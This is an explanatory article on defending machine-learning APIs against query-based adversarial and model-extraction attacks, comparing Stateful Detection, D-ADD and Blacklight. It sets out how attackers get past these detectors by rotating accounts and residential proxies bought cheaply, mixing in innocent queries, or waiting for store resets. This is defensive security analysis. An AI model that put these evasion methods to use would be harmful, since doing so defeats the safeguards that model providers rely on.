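When one flag closes an account, even a low false positive rate becomes a serious risk over many queries. If a detector independently flags 0.1% of ordinary queries, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. At 1%, the customer would face the same risk after 100 queries.

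A more informative test can detect an attack with fewer queries. Lee and colleagues look for similar queries, then examine how the model's scores change from one to the next. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. Scores for similar stills from a security camera show no such trend. They tried sequences of 5, 10 and 15 queries and chose 15 as the minimum length. At that length, their test caught every attack sequence and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones.

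If a service ran this test separately on each account, an attacker could send 14 queries from each before the test applied, and SurFree would need about 11 accounts. In practice, detection took more queries than the minimum, up to an average of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so for full-sized photographs the attacker would lose accounts only slightly faster than under Stateful Detection.

### The argument for a short window

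Another way to act sooner is to judge each account only on its latest queries. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a defense against model extraction. The method assumes that someone copying a model lacks the owner's training data and has to send other pictures, which differ as a group from those of ordinary customers. The service compares each account's last N queries, usually 16 or 32, with the training data.

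The comparison uses the model's internal description of each image, a list of numbers called its features. D-ADD sorts the images in the window by the class the model assigned to them. For each class c, it computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features, which describe where the images lie and how they spread. It then measures how far these are from the values for the training data:

d_c = ‖μ_train − μ_window‖² + tr[Σ_train + Σ_window − 2(Σ_train Σ_window)^½].

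The first part is the squared distance between the two means. The second part is zero when the two spreads are the same, and tr in it stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. D-ADD averages d_c over the classes in the window, giving more weight to classes with more images. If the average exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label instead of the model's answer.

D-ADD worked very well against an attacker using one account. Without it, an attacker who sent 50,000 pictures from a different collection to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.3% accuracy obtained a copy with 87.1% accuracy. With D-ADD, the copy's accuracy was 12.4%, close to guessing among ten classes, and the original model's accuracy on the test images did not fall.

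Mei and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil accounts threaten their defense but argue that a short window reduces the threat. They say that copying a model takes 6 million queries with ready-made pictures, or 20 million with generated ones, so an attacker facing a window of 64 or less would need thousands of accounts. At 64 queries per account, 6 million queries would take about 94,000 accounts. But the attack in their own CIFAR-10 test used only 50,000 pictures. With a window of 16, that attack would take about 3,100 accounts if the attacker left each one when its window was full. Some attackers need only two or three accounts to make an adversarial example.

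These figures are estimates, because Mei and colleagues did not test an attack from many accounts. The number of correct answers a new account can get depends partly on what its window contains at the start. D-ADD fills the window with random training images to avoid giving a new customer random labels by mistake. It therefore judges an attacker's first few images together with a larger number of training images.

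The researchers tested attackers who mix innocent-looking pictures into their queries. In their analysis, an attacker with H such pictures spaces them out so that each hides as many suspicious queries as possible. When the window is the limiting factor, at most N × H queries escape detection, so halving N halves this maximum. This limit applies to a single account. An attacker with many accounts could send the same innocent-looking pictures from each of them, and because the windows are separate, none would show the repetition.

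A short window also makes the statistics less reliable. Mei and colleagues found that larger windows generally separated attackers from honest customers more clearly. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, a basic version of the detector with a window of 32 missed over 30% of attack queries when its threshold was set to accept 95% of honest ones. They reduced this to below 5% by moving each image's features towards the centres of the classes it resembled. Customers whose pictures differ from the training data are still harder to tell from attackers. With a CIFAR-10 model, a window of 16 and the same 95% acceptance rate, the improved detector missed 0.03% of attack queries when honest customers sent pictures from the same collection as the training data, but 5.7% when they sent pictures of the same kinds of object from another source.

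A shorter memory would not help Stateful Detection, because an attacker could flush the history with fewer queries and might not need a new account. D-ADD avoids this problem only if innocent-looking pictures are scarce. Even then, its protection against rotation depends on how many accounts an attacker can open, and Mei and colleagues leave it to service providers to limit that number by other means.

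## The price of a new identity and attempts to raise it

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that limiting how many identities one party holds is almost impossible without a central authority. It concerns peer-to-peer systems, where strangers' computers work together without a central server. These systems guard against faulty or hostile machines by giving the same job to several participants, but this fails if one party secretly runs them all.

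In such a system, a participant can't see who owns another machine. It can only set each claimed identity a task that occupies a whole computer, such as a long calculation. Suppose an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system has to admit. The attacker can then complete

g = ⌊ρ⌋

tasks at once and hold g identities. Even this limit applies only if the system tests everyone at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker can earn identities one after another. Douceur considered equal resources and this degree of coordination unrealistic.

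A company that sells access to a model issues the accounts, so it is a central authority. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no way to ensure this. A sign-up form doesn't ensure it either, so companies ask for something harder to duplicate than a username, such as a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. A new account then costs as much as getting another number, card or document.

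### What rotation adds to the cost of an attack

The attacker pays for queries and for accounts, so the total cost is

C = Qp + Na,

where Q is the number of queries, p the price of each, N the number of accounts and a the price of an account. Take an attack of 1,000 queries at $1.50 per thousand, on a service that bans each account after 50 answers. The queries cost $1.50, and the attacker needs 20 accounts. These cost $2 at ten cents each and $200 at $10 each.

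An attacker who needs Q answers and gets m of them from each account before it is banned must buy about N = Q/m accounts. Each query then costs p + a/m, where p is the price of a query and a is the price of an account. Halving m therefore raises the attacker's cost as much as doubling a. But banning accounts sooner also catches more honest customers, so raising the account price is safer.

Honest customers also have to pay for an account, but only once. At $10 per account, an honest customer pays $10 and an attacker who needs 20 accounts pays $200. An attacker who needs only three accounts, as SurFree did against Stateful Detection, pays $30. To make that attack cost $1,000, the service would have to raise the price of an account to about $333, which few ordinary customers would accept. High account prices work better against model extraction. Using 50,000 queries to copy a model protected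 by D-ADD would take about 3,100 accounts, or $31,000 at $10 each.

### What accounts sell for

Many online services text a code to a new user's phone to check that a person is signing up. Vendors with racks of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to people who open accounts in bulk. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published by the university in December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last two columns show what 3 or 20 accounts would cost.

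| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | 3 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $14.79 | $98.60 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $9.72 | $64.80 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.78 | $5.20 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.30 | $2.00 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.24 | $1.60 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. These rules do little to protect a model service that accepts numbers from any country, because an attacker can buy the cheapest ones. Accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram cost more, about a dollar on average. Both apps show other users the country of a phone number, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number. Someone attacking a model doesn't need to pass as a local.

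Vendors sell verifications for AI services. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms covered and puts the typical price of a verification at around 50 cents. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer asks for a phone number when someone opens an account, only when a developer creates a first API key, the code that lets a program send queries.

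The advertised price understates the cost of a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. At a 21% success rate, a 26-cent verification comes to $1.24 per account if the vendor charges for failures. Much of the difference in success rates depends on whether the vendor uses physical SIM cards or virtual numbers. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data identifying them as business lines, so a service can raise the price of an account by refusing them. Requiring a payment card can raise the price further, but these figures don't include that cost.

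### One person with many addresses

Residential proxies make it cheap to rotate IP addresses as well as accounts. They are phones, computers and television boxes in people's homes that relay strangers' traffic, so a query seems to come from the home's internet connection. Some owners install the relaying software for a small payment, and others don't know it is there.

Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2026* (2026) compares 13 proxy providers. The median price was $3.75 per gigabyte for a customer buying five gigabytes, while grey-market sellers charged under 50 cents per gigabyte and sometimes as little as 15 cents. At the median price, 1,000 queries that each carry a 100-kilobyte photograph would use a tenth of a gigabyte and cost about 38 cents. These plans charge for data, not addresses, so an attacker can use a new address for every query at no extra cost. In the largest pool tested,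 3.6 million requests came from 3.24 million different addresses. The providers knew the test method in advance, so the results probably show them at their best.

Blocking known proxies helps only partly. Proxyway checked 20,000 addresses from each provider against a commercial database, which identified 17% to 56% of them as residential proxies. Proxyway does not fully trust such databases, and the addresses change too fast for blocklists to stay current. GreyNoise, a security company, analysed 4 billion sessions aimed at the edge of networks over 90 days and saw 78% of the residential addresses no more than twice. These sessions were not queries to AI models, but people attacking models can rent the same kind of connection.

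Law enforcement and technology companies have tried to reduce the supply of residential proxies. In January 2026, Google disrupted a large network called IPIDEA. Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses* reports that this cut the network's capacity by about 40%, and that its operators appear to have replaced some of the lost home connections with data-centre servers. This was a partial success, since websites can recognise data-centre addresses more easily than residential ones.

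In July, Google and the FBI acted against NetNut, one of the providers in Proxyway's tests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices and warns that operators who lose devices start buying capacity from their competitors. On November 2, Google announced the takedown of a network of more than 1.3 million television boxes that came with the relaying software preinstalled, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Proxyway collected most of its data in March and April, so prices may have risen since, but only a very large increase would matter to an attacker who spends 38 cents on addresses.

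### Many people behind one address

Blocking a residential proxy's address also blocks the household that owns the device, and often many other households. IPv4, the older and still common form of IP address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for everyone online. Internet providers therefore use carrier-grade network address translation, which puts many subscribers behind one public address. Subscribers do not choose this and usually do not know about it.

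Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common such addresses are, using hourly request counts from a global content delivery company. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly each day. They used a Fourier transform to split each address's traffic into regular waves, and classed an address as massively shared if its strongest wave had a period of 24 hours and its three strongest waves together accounted for more than 70% of the variation. When they combined traffic from single-household addresses, it generally took at least 50 to 100 households to pass this test.

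About 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses counted as massively shared, but they sent 41.1% of IPv4 traffic. Their share of traffic was more than half in Asia and Africa, compared with 29% in Europe and 32% in North America. In Somalia, it was 97%.

A per-address defense could cut off many honest users at once. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, 1,000 honest queries carry a 63% risk of a ban. A hundred households sharing one address reach that total with ten queries each.

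Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, measured harm of this kind in *One IP address, many users*. They found that websites limited traffic from addresses behind carrier-grade translation three times as often as traffic from other addresses, even though automated programs sent a smaller share of the requests from the shared addresses (an average of 7%, compared with 13.1%). The likely reason is that many people's legitimate requests add up to a total that looks excessive for one person.

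A service could set higher limits for addresses it knows to be shared. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier that was 98% accurate at distinguishing shared addresses from single-subscriber addresses and proxies. Most of its errors were proxies misclassified as shared addresses, usually because ordinary broadband customers had neighbouring addresses. Residential proxies are particularly likely to have such neighbours, so higher limits would also benefit some attackers.

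The newer IPv6 system has enough addresses for everyone, and Hsu and colleagues found that only 5.6% of IPv6 traffic came from massively shared addresses. But a single home typically receives a block of 2⁶⁴ addresses, so a service has to treat the whole block as one sender. Many people also can't use IPv6 yet. Only about half of the traffic from internet providers' customers behind massively shared IPv4 addresses came from connections that also had IPv6, and in Africa less than a fifth did.

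### Identity documents

A government document is much harder to duplicate than a phone number or an address. In April 2025, Singh reported in Business Standard that OpenAI was planning to require such a document from organisations that wanted access to certain advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An attacker with one document would need 1,710 days, or almost five years, to verify 20 organisations, but only 180 days to verify three. The attacker could shorten the wait by recruiting other people or using their documents.

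OpenAI now also reviews an organisation's business records and may ask the person applying for a selfie. Its stricter programme for security researchers, Trusted Access for Cyber, requires members to pass an identity check and, since September 2026, to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Because the passkey depends on a secret held in a physical device, a verified account is harder to steal or sell than one that needs only a password.

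Document checks can also make bans last, because a service can refuse a document it recognises from a banned account. But an attacker can still use cheap accounts to target any model or feature that does not require a check.

Identity checks exclude people who lack an accepted document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company requires a check for a few uses. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards only in physical form, and refuses temporary paper documents and student cards. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries it supports.

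Customers who verify their identity give up more privacy than the document alone reveals, because the company can then attach a legal name to their account records. These records already link each customer's queries, which may include private photographs or medical questions, and network addresses and timestamps can show where the customer was and when. An employee, a court or someone who breaks into the system could then learn what a particular person asked.

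To limit the risk, Anthropic has its verification partner, Persona, store the documents and selfies. Anthropic does not copy them, although it can view them, for example to review an appeal, and it says it does not use the data for training. Such arrangements create a different risk, because a few vendors hold sensitive documents from many people. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about this concentration.

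### Puzzles that get harder with suspicion

A service can also make users spend computing time on queries. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) proposes making users solve a puzzle before they can read the model's answer. In a typical puzzle, the user must find a number that gives a hash beginning with b zeros in binary. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes about 2ᵇ attempts, but the service can check the solution with one calculation.

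The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much information the account's queries have extracted from the model. Dziedzic and colleagues estimate this with PATE, a technique from privacy research that uses a group of models trained on separate parts of the data. The more these models disagree about a query, the more its answer reveals. Users whose queries reveal little get easy puzzles. The researchers report that the method increased an attacker's computing effort up to 100-fold and a regular user's at most twofold. Unlike defenses that return wrong answers, it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, so a false alarm only delays an honest customer.

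Because the estimate is tied to an account, switching between accounts weakens this defense too. Suppose an account's first suspicious query requires one unit of work, its second requires two, and so on, so that n queries require n(n + 1)/2 units. An attacker who sends 1,000 queries from one account does 500,500 units of work. Sending 50 queries from each of 20 accounts takes 25,500 units, about a twentieth as much. The service could avoid this by giving everyone hard puzzles from the start, but then honest customers would have to solve them too.

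Puzzles also do little to slow the newest attacks on classifiers. If every puzzle took a minute, an adversarial example that needs 146 queries would take less than two and a half hours longer to make. Honest customers would wait a minute for every answer, and those with old phones would wait longer. Douceur's ratio ρ applies here too, because the service has to set puzzles that its weakest customers can solve, and an attacker with many fast machines can solve many of them at once. Puzzles require no documents and exclude no one by nationality, but the service still has to keep a record for each account to set the difficulty.

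### Limits without names

Cryptography can let a service check that someone is entitled to send a query without learning who they are. Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, does this with tokens. An issuer checks the user once, perhaps through an existing account or a genuine device, and then signs several tokens. The user includes one with each request to a service, which can verify the signature but can't tell whom the issuer gave the token to.

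One version uses the blind signatures that inspired query blinding. The issuer has a public key (n, e) and a secret exponent d. The user picks a random token t and a random number r, and sends the issuer

b = H(t) · rᵉ mod n,

where H is a hash function. The issuer returns bᵈ, which equals H(t)ᵈ · r mod n. Dividing by r leaves s = H(t)ᵈ mod n, a valid signature on t. When the user later spends the token, the service checks that sᵉ = H(t) mod n and that nobody has spent t before. The issuer saw only b, which the random factor r had disguised, so even an issuer and a service that compared records could not match the token to the user from these numbers.

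If the issuer gives each person k tokens a day, an attack of Q queries takes at least Q/k person-days. With 1,000 tokens a day, the 50,000 queries against D-ADD would take one person 50 days, or 50 people one day. An attack of 146 queries would use less than a sixth of one person's daily tokens. A quota low enough to stop that attack would also stop many ordinary customers from using the service.

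Unlinkable tokens also deprive the service of the history that Stateful Detection and PRADA examine. If the service detects an attack, it can reject the query but has no account to close. Tokens therefore work best with defenses that compare queries regardless of sender.

Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and other researchers proposed in 2024, would preserve more of what a per-account defense needs. An issuer would give each person one credential, perhaps after checking a passport. The holder could prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The credential would also produce a pseudonym that stays the same at one service and differs at every other. A model service could use the pseudonym to keep a query history and enforce a ban, without learning the customer's name or being able to track them on other services. The service would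 still hold the full query history for each pseudonym, and queries often contain clues to who sent them.

Such a scheme still needs the authority that Douceur described. The issuer must ensure that no one gets two credentials, and a service that accepts several issuers may give one person an identity from each. Like direct document checks, the scheme excludes people who cannot meet an issuer's requirements. The cryptography also cannot stop people from renting out their credentials, so an attacker who needs three accounts would only have to find three people willing to rent theirs.

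## Matching each query against everyone's queries

If a service compares each new query with the queries of all its customers, an attacker gains nothing by changing accounts or addresses. Li and colleagues found Stateful Detection and PRADA far too slow for this. Their own defense, Blacklight, can check a small image against a million earlier ones in a few milliseconds.

### Why the older defenses are too slow

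With a million CIFAR-10 images in a single history, Stateful Detection took 12 seconds to check each new query and PRADA took 3.4 seconds.

Adding computers would help only temporarily, because the work grows faster than the traffic. Suppose a service starts each day with an empty history and receives a million queries. The history holds half a million queries on average, and the time per check grows with its size, so Stateful Detection needs an average of about 6 seconds per query, or 69 days of computing for one day's traffic. Ten times the traffic would mean ten times as many checks, each taking ten times as long, so the work would grow a hundredfold. Li and colleagues wanted a defense that could handle traffic like Facebook's, whose moderation systems processed an average of 300 million images a day.

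Comparing the images pixel by pixel is even slower. With full-sized ImageNet images, comparing one query with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on a six-core server.

Companies that search for copyrighted or illegal pictures use a faster method, perceptual hashing. It gives each picture a short code that changes little when someone crops or recolours the picture. The service can look the code up in a table without going through the other entries. But different photographs of the same object can also get similar codes, which causes false alarms. When Li and colleagues tried dhash, a common perceptual hash, it flagged over 10% of ordinary photographs from Flickr and 67% of frames from videos. They needed a method that was as fast but matched only nearly identical images.

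### How Blacklight fingerprints an image

Blacklight reduces each image to 50 hashes and counts how many of them also belong to an earlier image. It hashes many small pieces of the image separately because a single hash of the whole image would miss a copy with one altered pixel. Blacklight uses a cryptographic hash function, whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Blacklight first quantizes them, which means sorting them into a few broad bands:

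Q(x) = ⌊((x + s) mod 255) / q⌋.

Here x is a colour value, and s is a secret random number called a salt. Each position in the image has its own salt, which stays the same across queries. The mod operation wraps sums of 255 or more back to the start of the scale. With the default q of 50, the result is a whole number from 0 to 5. A small change to x usually leaves the result the same, and the salt prevents an attacker from knowing at which values of x the result changes. The check uses these coarse values, but if the query passes, the model receives the original image.

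Blacklight then writes the values in one long line and slides a window along it, one value at a time. With a window of 20, this gives

3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053

overlapping segments. It hashes each segment together with another secret salt, sorts the 3,053 hashes by size and keeps the 50 largest. These are the image's fingerprint.

Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes from each image, so it keeps mostly the same hashes for similar images. If it picked 50 at random each time, two identical images would share less than one hash on average. An attacker who doesn't know the salts can't tell which segments will produce the largest hashes.

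This example uses a strip of eight values, a window of three values and a fingerprint of four hashes, with invented two-digit numbers in place of real hashes. The salts are 36, 5, 80, 10, 100, 55, 20 and 70.

| Step | First query | Slightly altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 12, 60, 130, 200, 90, 40, 170, 220 | 15, 58, 131, 198, 93, 41, 168, 221 |
| After adding the salts (mod 255) | 48, 65, 210, 210, 190, 95, 190, 35 | 51, 63, 211, 208, 193, 96, 188, 36 |
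| Bands | 0, 1, 4, 4, 3, 1, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 3, 1, 3, 0 |
| Hashes of the six segments | 37, 82, 15, 64, 91, 58 | 73, 82, 15, 64, 91, 58 |
| Four largest hashes | 91, 82, 64, 58 | 91, 82, 73, 64 |

All eight values changed, but only the first moved to a different band. This altered one segment, so the two fingerprints still share three of their four hashes. In a real image, most values belong to 20 segments, so a change of band usually alters 20 of the 3,053 hashes.

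The same reasoning shows how close two images have to be for their fingerprints to match. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by 1, about 2.4% of the values change band. A segment of 20 values then has a 62% chance of staying the same, so the two fingerprints should share about 31 of their 50 hashes. If every value moves by 10, less than 1% of the segments stay the same. Two separate photographs of the same object usually differ by much more than that.

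### Finding a match in the store

The global store is a table that lists, for each hash, the earlier queries whose fingerprints contain it. Blacklight looks up the new query's 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears. If any appears more than 25 times, Blacklight flags the new query. It also adds the new query's fingerprint to the store so that later queries can match it.

Blacklight can flag a query that nearly duplicates just one earlier query, so it can flag an attacker's second query. It can flag nearly all of the attacker's queries, compared with at most one in 51 for Stateful Detection.

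The settings balance catching attacks against rejecting honest queries. Li and colleagues found that widening the bands to about 50 caught many more attack queries. Widening them further helped little against most attacks, and near a width of 100 the false positive rate rose above 0.1%. Longer windows reduced false positives but missed more attack queries. The researchers used a window of 50 for handwritten digits, because different digits share a large black background, and for ImageNet, because its pictures are bigger.

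### Why Blacklight rejects queries and does not ban accounts

A match in a global store can involve two unrelated customers, such as tourists who photograph the same tower. Closing the second tourist's account would punish that customer severely just for submitting a similar photo later.

Such bans would soon affect most regular customers. Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.37% on ordinary photographs. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 independent queries has a 98% chance of at least one false match. Bans would also do little to deter an attacker with many accounts.

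Li and colleagues also considered sending attackers misleading answers. This would take more computing and record-keeping, and the service would have to avoid giving a correct answer by accident.

Rejection works only if the defense has high detection coverage. Suppose an attack needs Q answers and the defense rejects a share c of its queries. If every answer were equally useful, the attacker would have to send

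Q / (1 − c)

queries. At 50% coverage, this only doubles the attacker's work, but at 98% it multiplies it by 50. In practice, the answers are not equally useful. The attacker learns most from queries close to the current image, and those are the ones Blacklight is most likely to reject.

A service could still use account records alongside Blacklight. An account with 48 flags in 50 queries is much more suspicious than one with a single flag in 1,000. But a shop with a fixed security camera could also collect many flags, so the service would need to look at the images before closing the account.

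### Tests against eight attacks

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image recognition tasks: handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10's small pictures and ImageNet's larger ones. They ran eight attacks on each task, with 1,000 starting images per attack for the first three tasks and 500 for ImageNet. Each attack had to make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label and could send up to 100,000 queries.

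Blacklight detected every attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded on any task, even though the attackers kept sending queries after each rejection. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The success rates and query counts are for an undefended model, and the last column shows how many queries the model answered before Blacklight first detected the attack.

| Attack | Success rate without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Detection coverage | Queries answered before detection |
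|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 100% | 12,621 | 98.3% | 2 |
| NES, labels only | 89% | 67,126 | 98.7% | 2 |
| ECO | 89% | 16,887 | 99.4% | 2 |
| Boundary | 95% | 6,082 | 64.4% | 25 |
| HSJA | 100% | 1,205 | 97.1% | 7 |
| QEBA | 99% | 1,009 | 96.9% | 6 |
| SurFree | 100% | 1,396 | 96.8% | 8 |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 1,198 | 97.3% | 7 |

ECO searches a limited set of changes to the image instead of estimating a gradient. SurFree also avoids estimating a gradient and uses the geometry of the decision boundary to choose directions to try. Policy-Driven is a version of HSJA that trains a small neural network to pick promising directions.

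Some of these attacks were weak even against undefended models. The labels-only version of NES fooled the digit classifier only 1% of the time and the ImageNet classifier 20% of the time, so stopping it on those classifiers is only weak evidence that a defense works. The results for HSJA, QEBA and SurFree are more informative because those attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time against undefended models on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

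Unlike with the other attacks, Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the Boundary attack's queries on the three tasks with smaller images, though it flagged 95% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues say that Blacklight detects the Boundary attack later because the attack moves so slowly towards the original image. When they let it send up to a million queries, the share of queries flagged on CIFAR-10 rose to 69.7%, and the attack still never succeeded.

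The number of answers alone can't explain that failure. By the formula above, at 64.4% coverage the Boundary attack would need about 17,000 queries to get its usual 6,082 answers, and HSJA would need about 42,000 to get its usual number. Both figures are well below the limit of 100,000, yet neither attack succeeded once. The rejections probably removed the answers the attacks needed most. However, these attackers did not adjust their queries to avoid rejection, and Feng and colleagues later defeated Blacklight with attacks that do adjust theirs.

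Most of these attacks also needed many more queries than the best ones do now. To simulate faster attacks, Li and colleagues kept only an evenly spaced sample of the queries from five existing attacks. With 50 queries per attack, Blacklight detected every attack of four kinds and 89% of the Boundary attacks. With 10 queries, the detection rate ranged from 31% for the labels-only version of NES to 100% for ECO. An attack counted as detected if Blacklight flagged at least one of its queries, so these rates do not measure how many answers a real 50-query attack would still receive.

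They also tested two real attacks that use a substitute model to reduce the number of queries. These attacks averaged 1,473 and 1,240 queries on CIFAR-10, and Blacklight flagged about 99% of those queries. A substitute model helps the attacker choose a better starting point, but the rest of the search still produces near-duplicates.

### Speed and storage

With a million fingerprints in the store, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a CIFAR-10 image on a desktop computer. This adds 8% to 16% to the classifier's 50-millisecond response time. Unlike the older defenses, Blacklight did not slow down as the store grew from empty to a million queries.

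Computing hashes takes up about 99% of the running time. An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so a 50-value window that moves one value at a time produces 150,479 segments, about 49 times as many as for CIFAR-10. Moving the window 25 values at a time reduces this to about 6,000, and Li and colleagues found that step size had little effect on accuracy. They also wrote a GPU version that was about 20 times as fast, taking 0.4 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 20 milliseconds for an ImageNet image.

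A fingerprint takes at most 1.6 kilobytes, about three times as much as an image's record in Stateful Detection. A million fingerprints need about 2 gigabytes. At the same rate, 300 million images a day would need around 500 to 600 gigabytes, which a large company could easily provide. The lookup speed at that size is less certain, because Li and colleagues measured it only up to a million queries and left a more efficient lookup to future work.

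### Text classifiers

Attacks on text classifiers also send many near-copies of the same text, usually changing one word or a few letters at a time. To fingerprint text, Blacklight replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then quantizes the numbers, hashes them in a sliding window and keeps the largest hashes, as it does for images. Text fingerprints are smaller than image fingerprints because sentences produce shorter lists of numbers, but a match still requires two fingerprints to share more than half of their hashes.

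Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier for IMDb film reviews. Without a defense, the TextBugger, TextFooler and HardLabel attacks succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, using 537 to 4,642 queries on average. Blacklight flagged at least 99.7% of the queries in each attack, and none of the attacks succeeded. The false positive rate was 0.49%.

Film reviews are a favourable test because two people rarely write the same one. Many businesses send templated text, such as delivery notices in which only the name and date change. Two such notices could share most of their segments, but the test included no text like this.

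### Honest queries that look like an attack

To measure how often honest users' queries match by coincidence, Li and colleagues sent a million randomly chosen ImageNet pictures to Blacklight without clearing the store. It flagged 0.37% of them.

They then made the test harder by using photographs of similar things, downloading 80,000 from Flickr for each of 20 search terms, such as "teapot" and "peacock". The average false positive rate was again 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". Blacklight also flagged 1.74% of about 554,000 frames from a collection of YouTube clips of celebrities.

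Even at these low percentages, a large service would reject many honest queries. According to *Use Lens to search your screen while you browse on iOS* (Blair and Sexton, 2025), people make more than 20 billion visual searches a month with Google Lens, which identifies things in pictures, or about 667 million a day. The table shows how many honest queries services of different sizes would reject each day at the measured rates.

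| Queries per day | Rejected at 0.37% | Rejected at 1.74% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,700 | 17,400 |
| 300 million | 1.1 million | 5.2 million |
| 667 million | 2.5 million | 11.6 million |

The real numbers could be much higher, because the rate depends on how many images are in the store. If any two unrelated images have the same small chance r of matching, a query that arrives when the store holds n images has about an n × r chance of being falsely rejected, as long as n × r is small. Ten times as much traffic between resets would then mean about ten times the false positive rate and a hundred times as many false rejections. This is only a rough guide, since real photographs don't match at random, but a rate measured on a million images can't safely be applied to hundreds of millions.

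The tests also left out exact duplicates, which always match. Li and colleagues removed 33,227 identical frames from the video collection before sending the rest. With those frames included, Blacklight would have flagged about 7% of all the frames. Flickr searches also returned an average of about 1,000 exact duplicates each. Real customers often send the same picture twice, for example after a failed connection, and many people may send a service the same popular picture. A service could handle exact repeats by returning its earlier answer, which would teach an attacker nothing new, but the service would then have to store its answers as well as the fingerprints.

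If Blacklight rejects a customer's picture by mistake, sending it again won't help. The new query will match the fingerprints already stored, so the service will keep rejecting the picture until it clears them.

Some customers would have this problem constantly. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 stills from security cameras. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its default settings for CIFAR-10 and 96 with those for ImageNet. These figures count sequences, so they do not show how many stills a customer would lose, but they suggest that the YouTube result is too optimistic for fixed cameras, whose pictures keep the same background.

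Lee and colleagues also searched for settings that maximized Blacklight's overall accuracy. The tuned version flagged none of the camera sequences, but it detected only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 of 100 on ImageNet, while the default version had detected all of them. A service with many customers who submit camera footage would therefore have to choose between missing attacks and rejecting ordinary footage, unless it added another test to distinguish them.

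### Clearing the store

Clearing the store limits its size and the number of chance matches, but it also prevents the defense from matching new queries to an attacker's earlier ones. Li and colleagues tested attackers who stop whenever Blacklight rejects a query and continue after the store is next cleared. On CIFAR-10, all five attacks they tried eventually succeeded.

| Attack | Average resets needed | Average queries |
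|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 1,092 | 1,121 |
| Boundary | 2,285 | 6,160 |
| NES, with scores | 11,471 | 12,695 |
| ECO | 16,590 | 16,591 |
| NES, labels only | 65,837 | 67,099 |

If the service clears the store once a day, HSJA takes almost exactly three years. Li and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper that a service can lengthen the delay by clearing the store less often. With weekly resets, HSJA would take about 21 years, but the store would hold seven times as many fingerprints, and more queries from honest users would match.

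The three-year figure comes from attacks that needed over a thousand queries. HSJA got only about one query past Blacklight between resets. At one query a day, the fast attacks that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 would take four to five months, though those attacks had an easier goal.

An attacker can also work on many images at once. Queries based on unrelated photographs rarely match each other, so the attacker can send one query per photograph after every reset. A thousand adversarial examples would then take about as long as one. Resets therefore hinder an attacker who quickly needs a particular image much more than one who wants a large collection and can wait.

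### What a rejection reveals about other customers

A service that uses Blacklight does not need to know who sent a query, but one customer can learn from its rejections what another has sent. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that if someone sends a picture and the service refuses it, they can infer that the service has already received a nearly identical one.

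Researchers tested this with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Blacklight had already received 1,000 of them, which stood for other customers' queries, and had never seen the rest. It rejected every image in the first group and none in the second, so an attacker could tell every time whether an image had been submitted before. An unrelated image that happens to match could mislead the attacker, but Blacklight is designed to make such matches rare. The rarer they are, the stronger the evidence from a rejection that another customer submitted the image.

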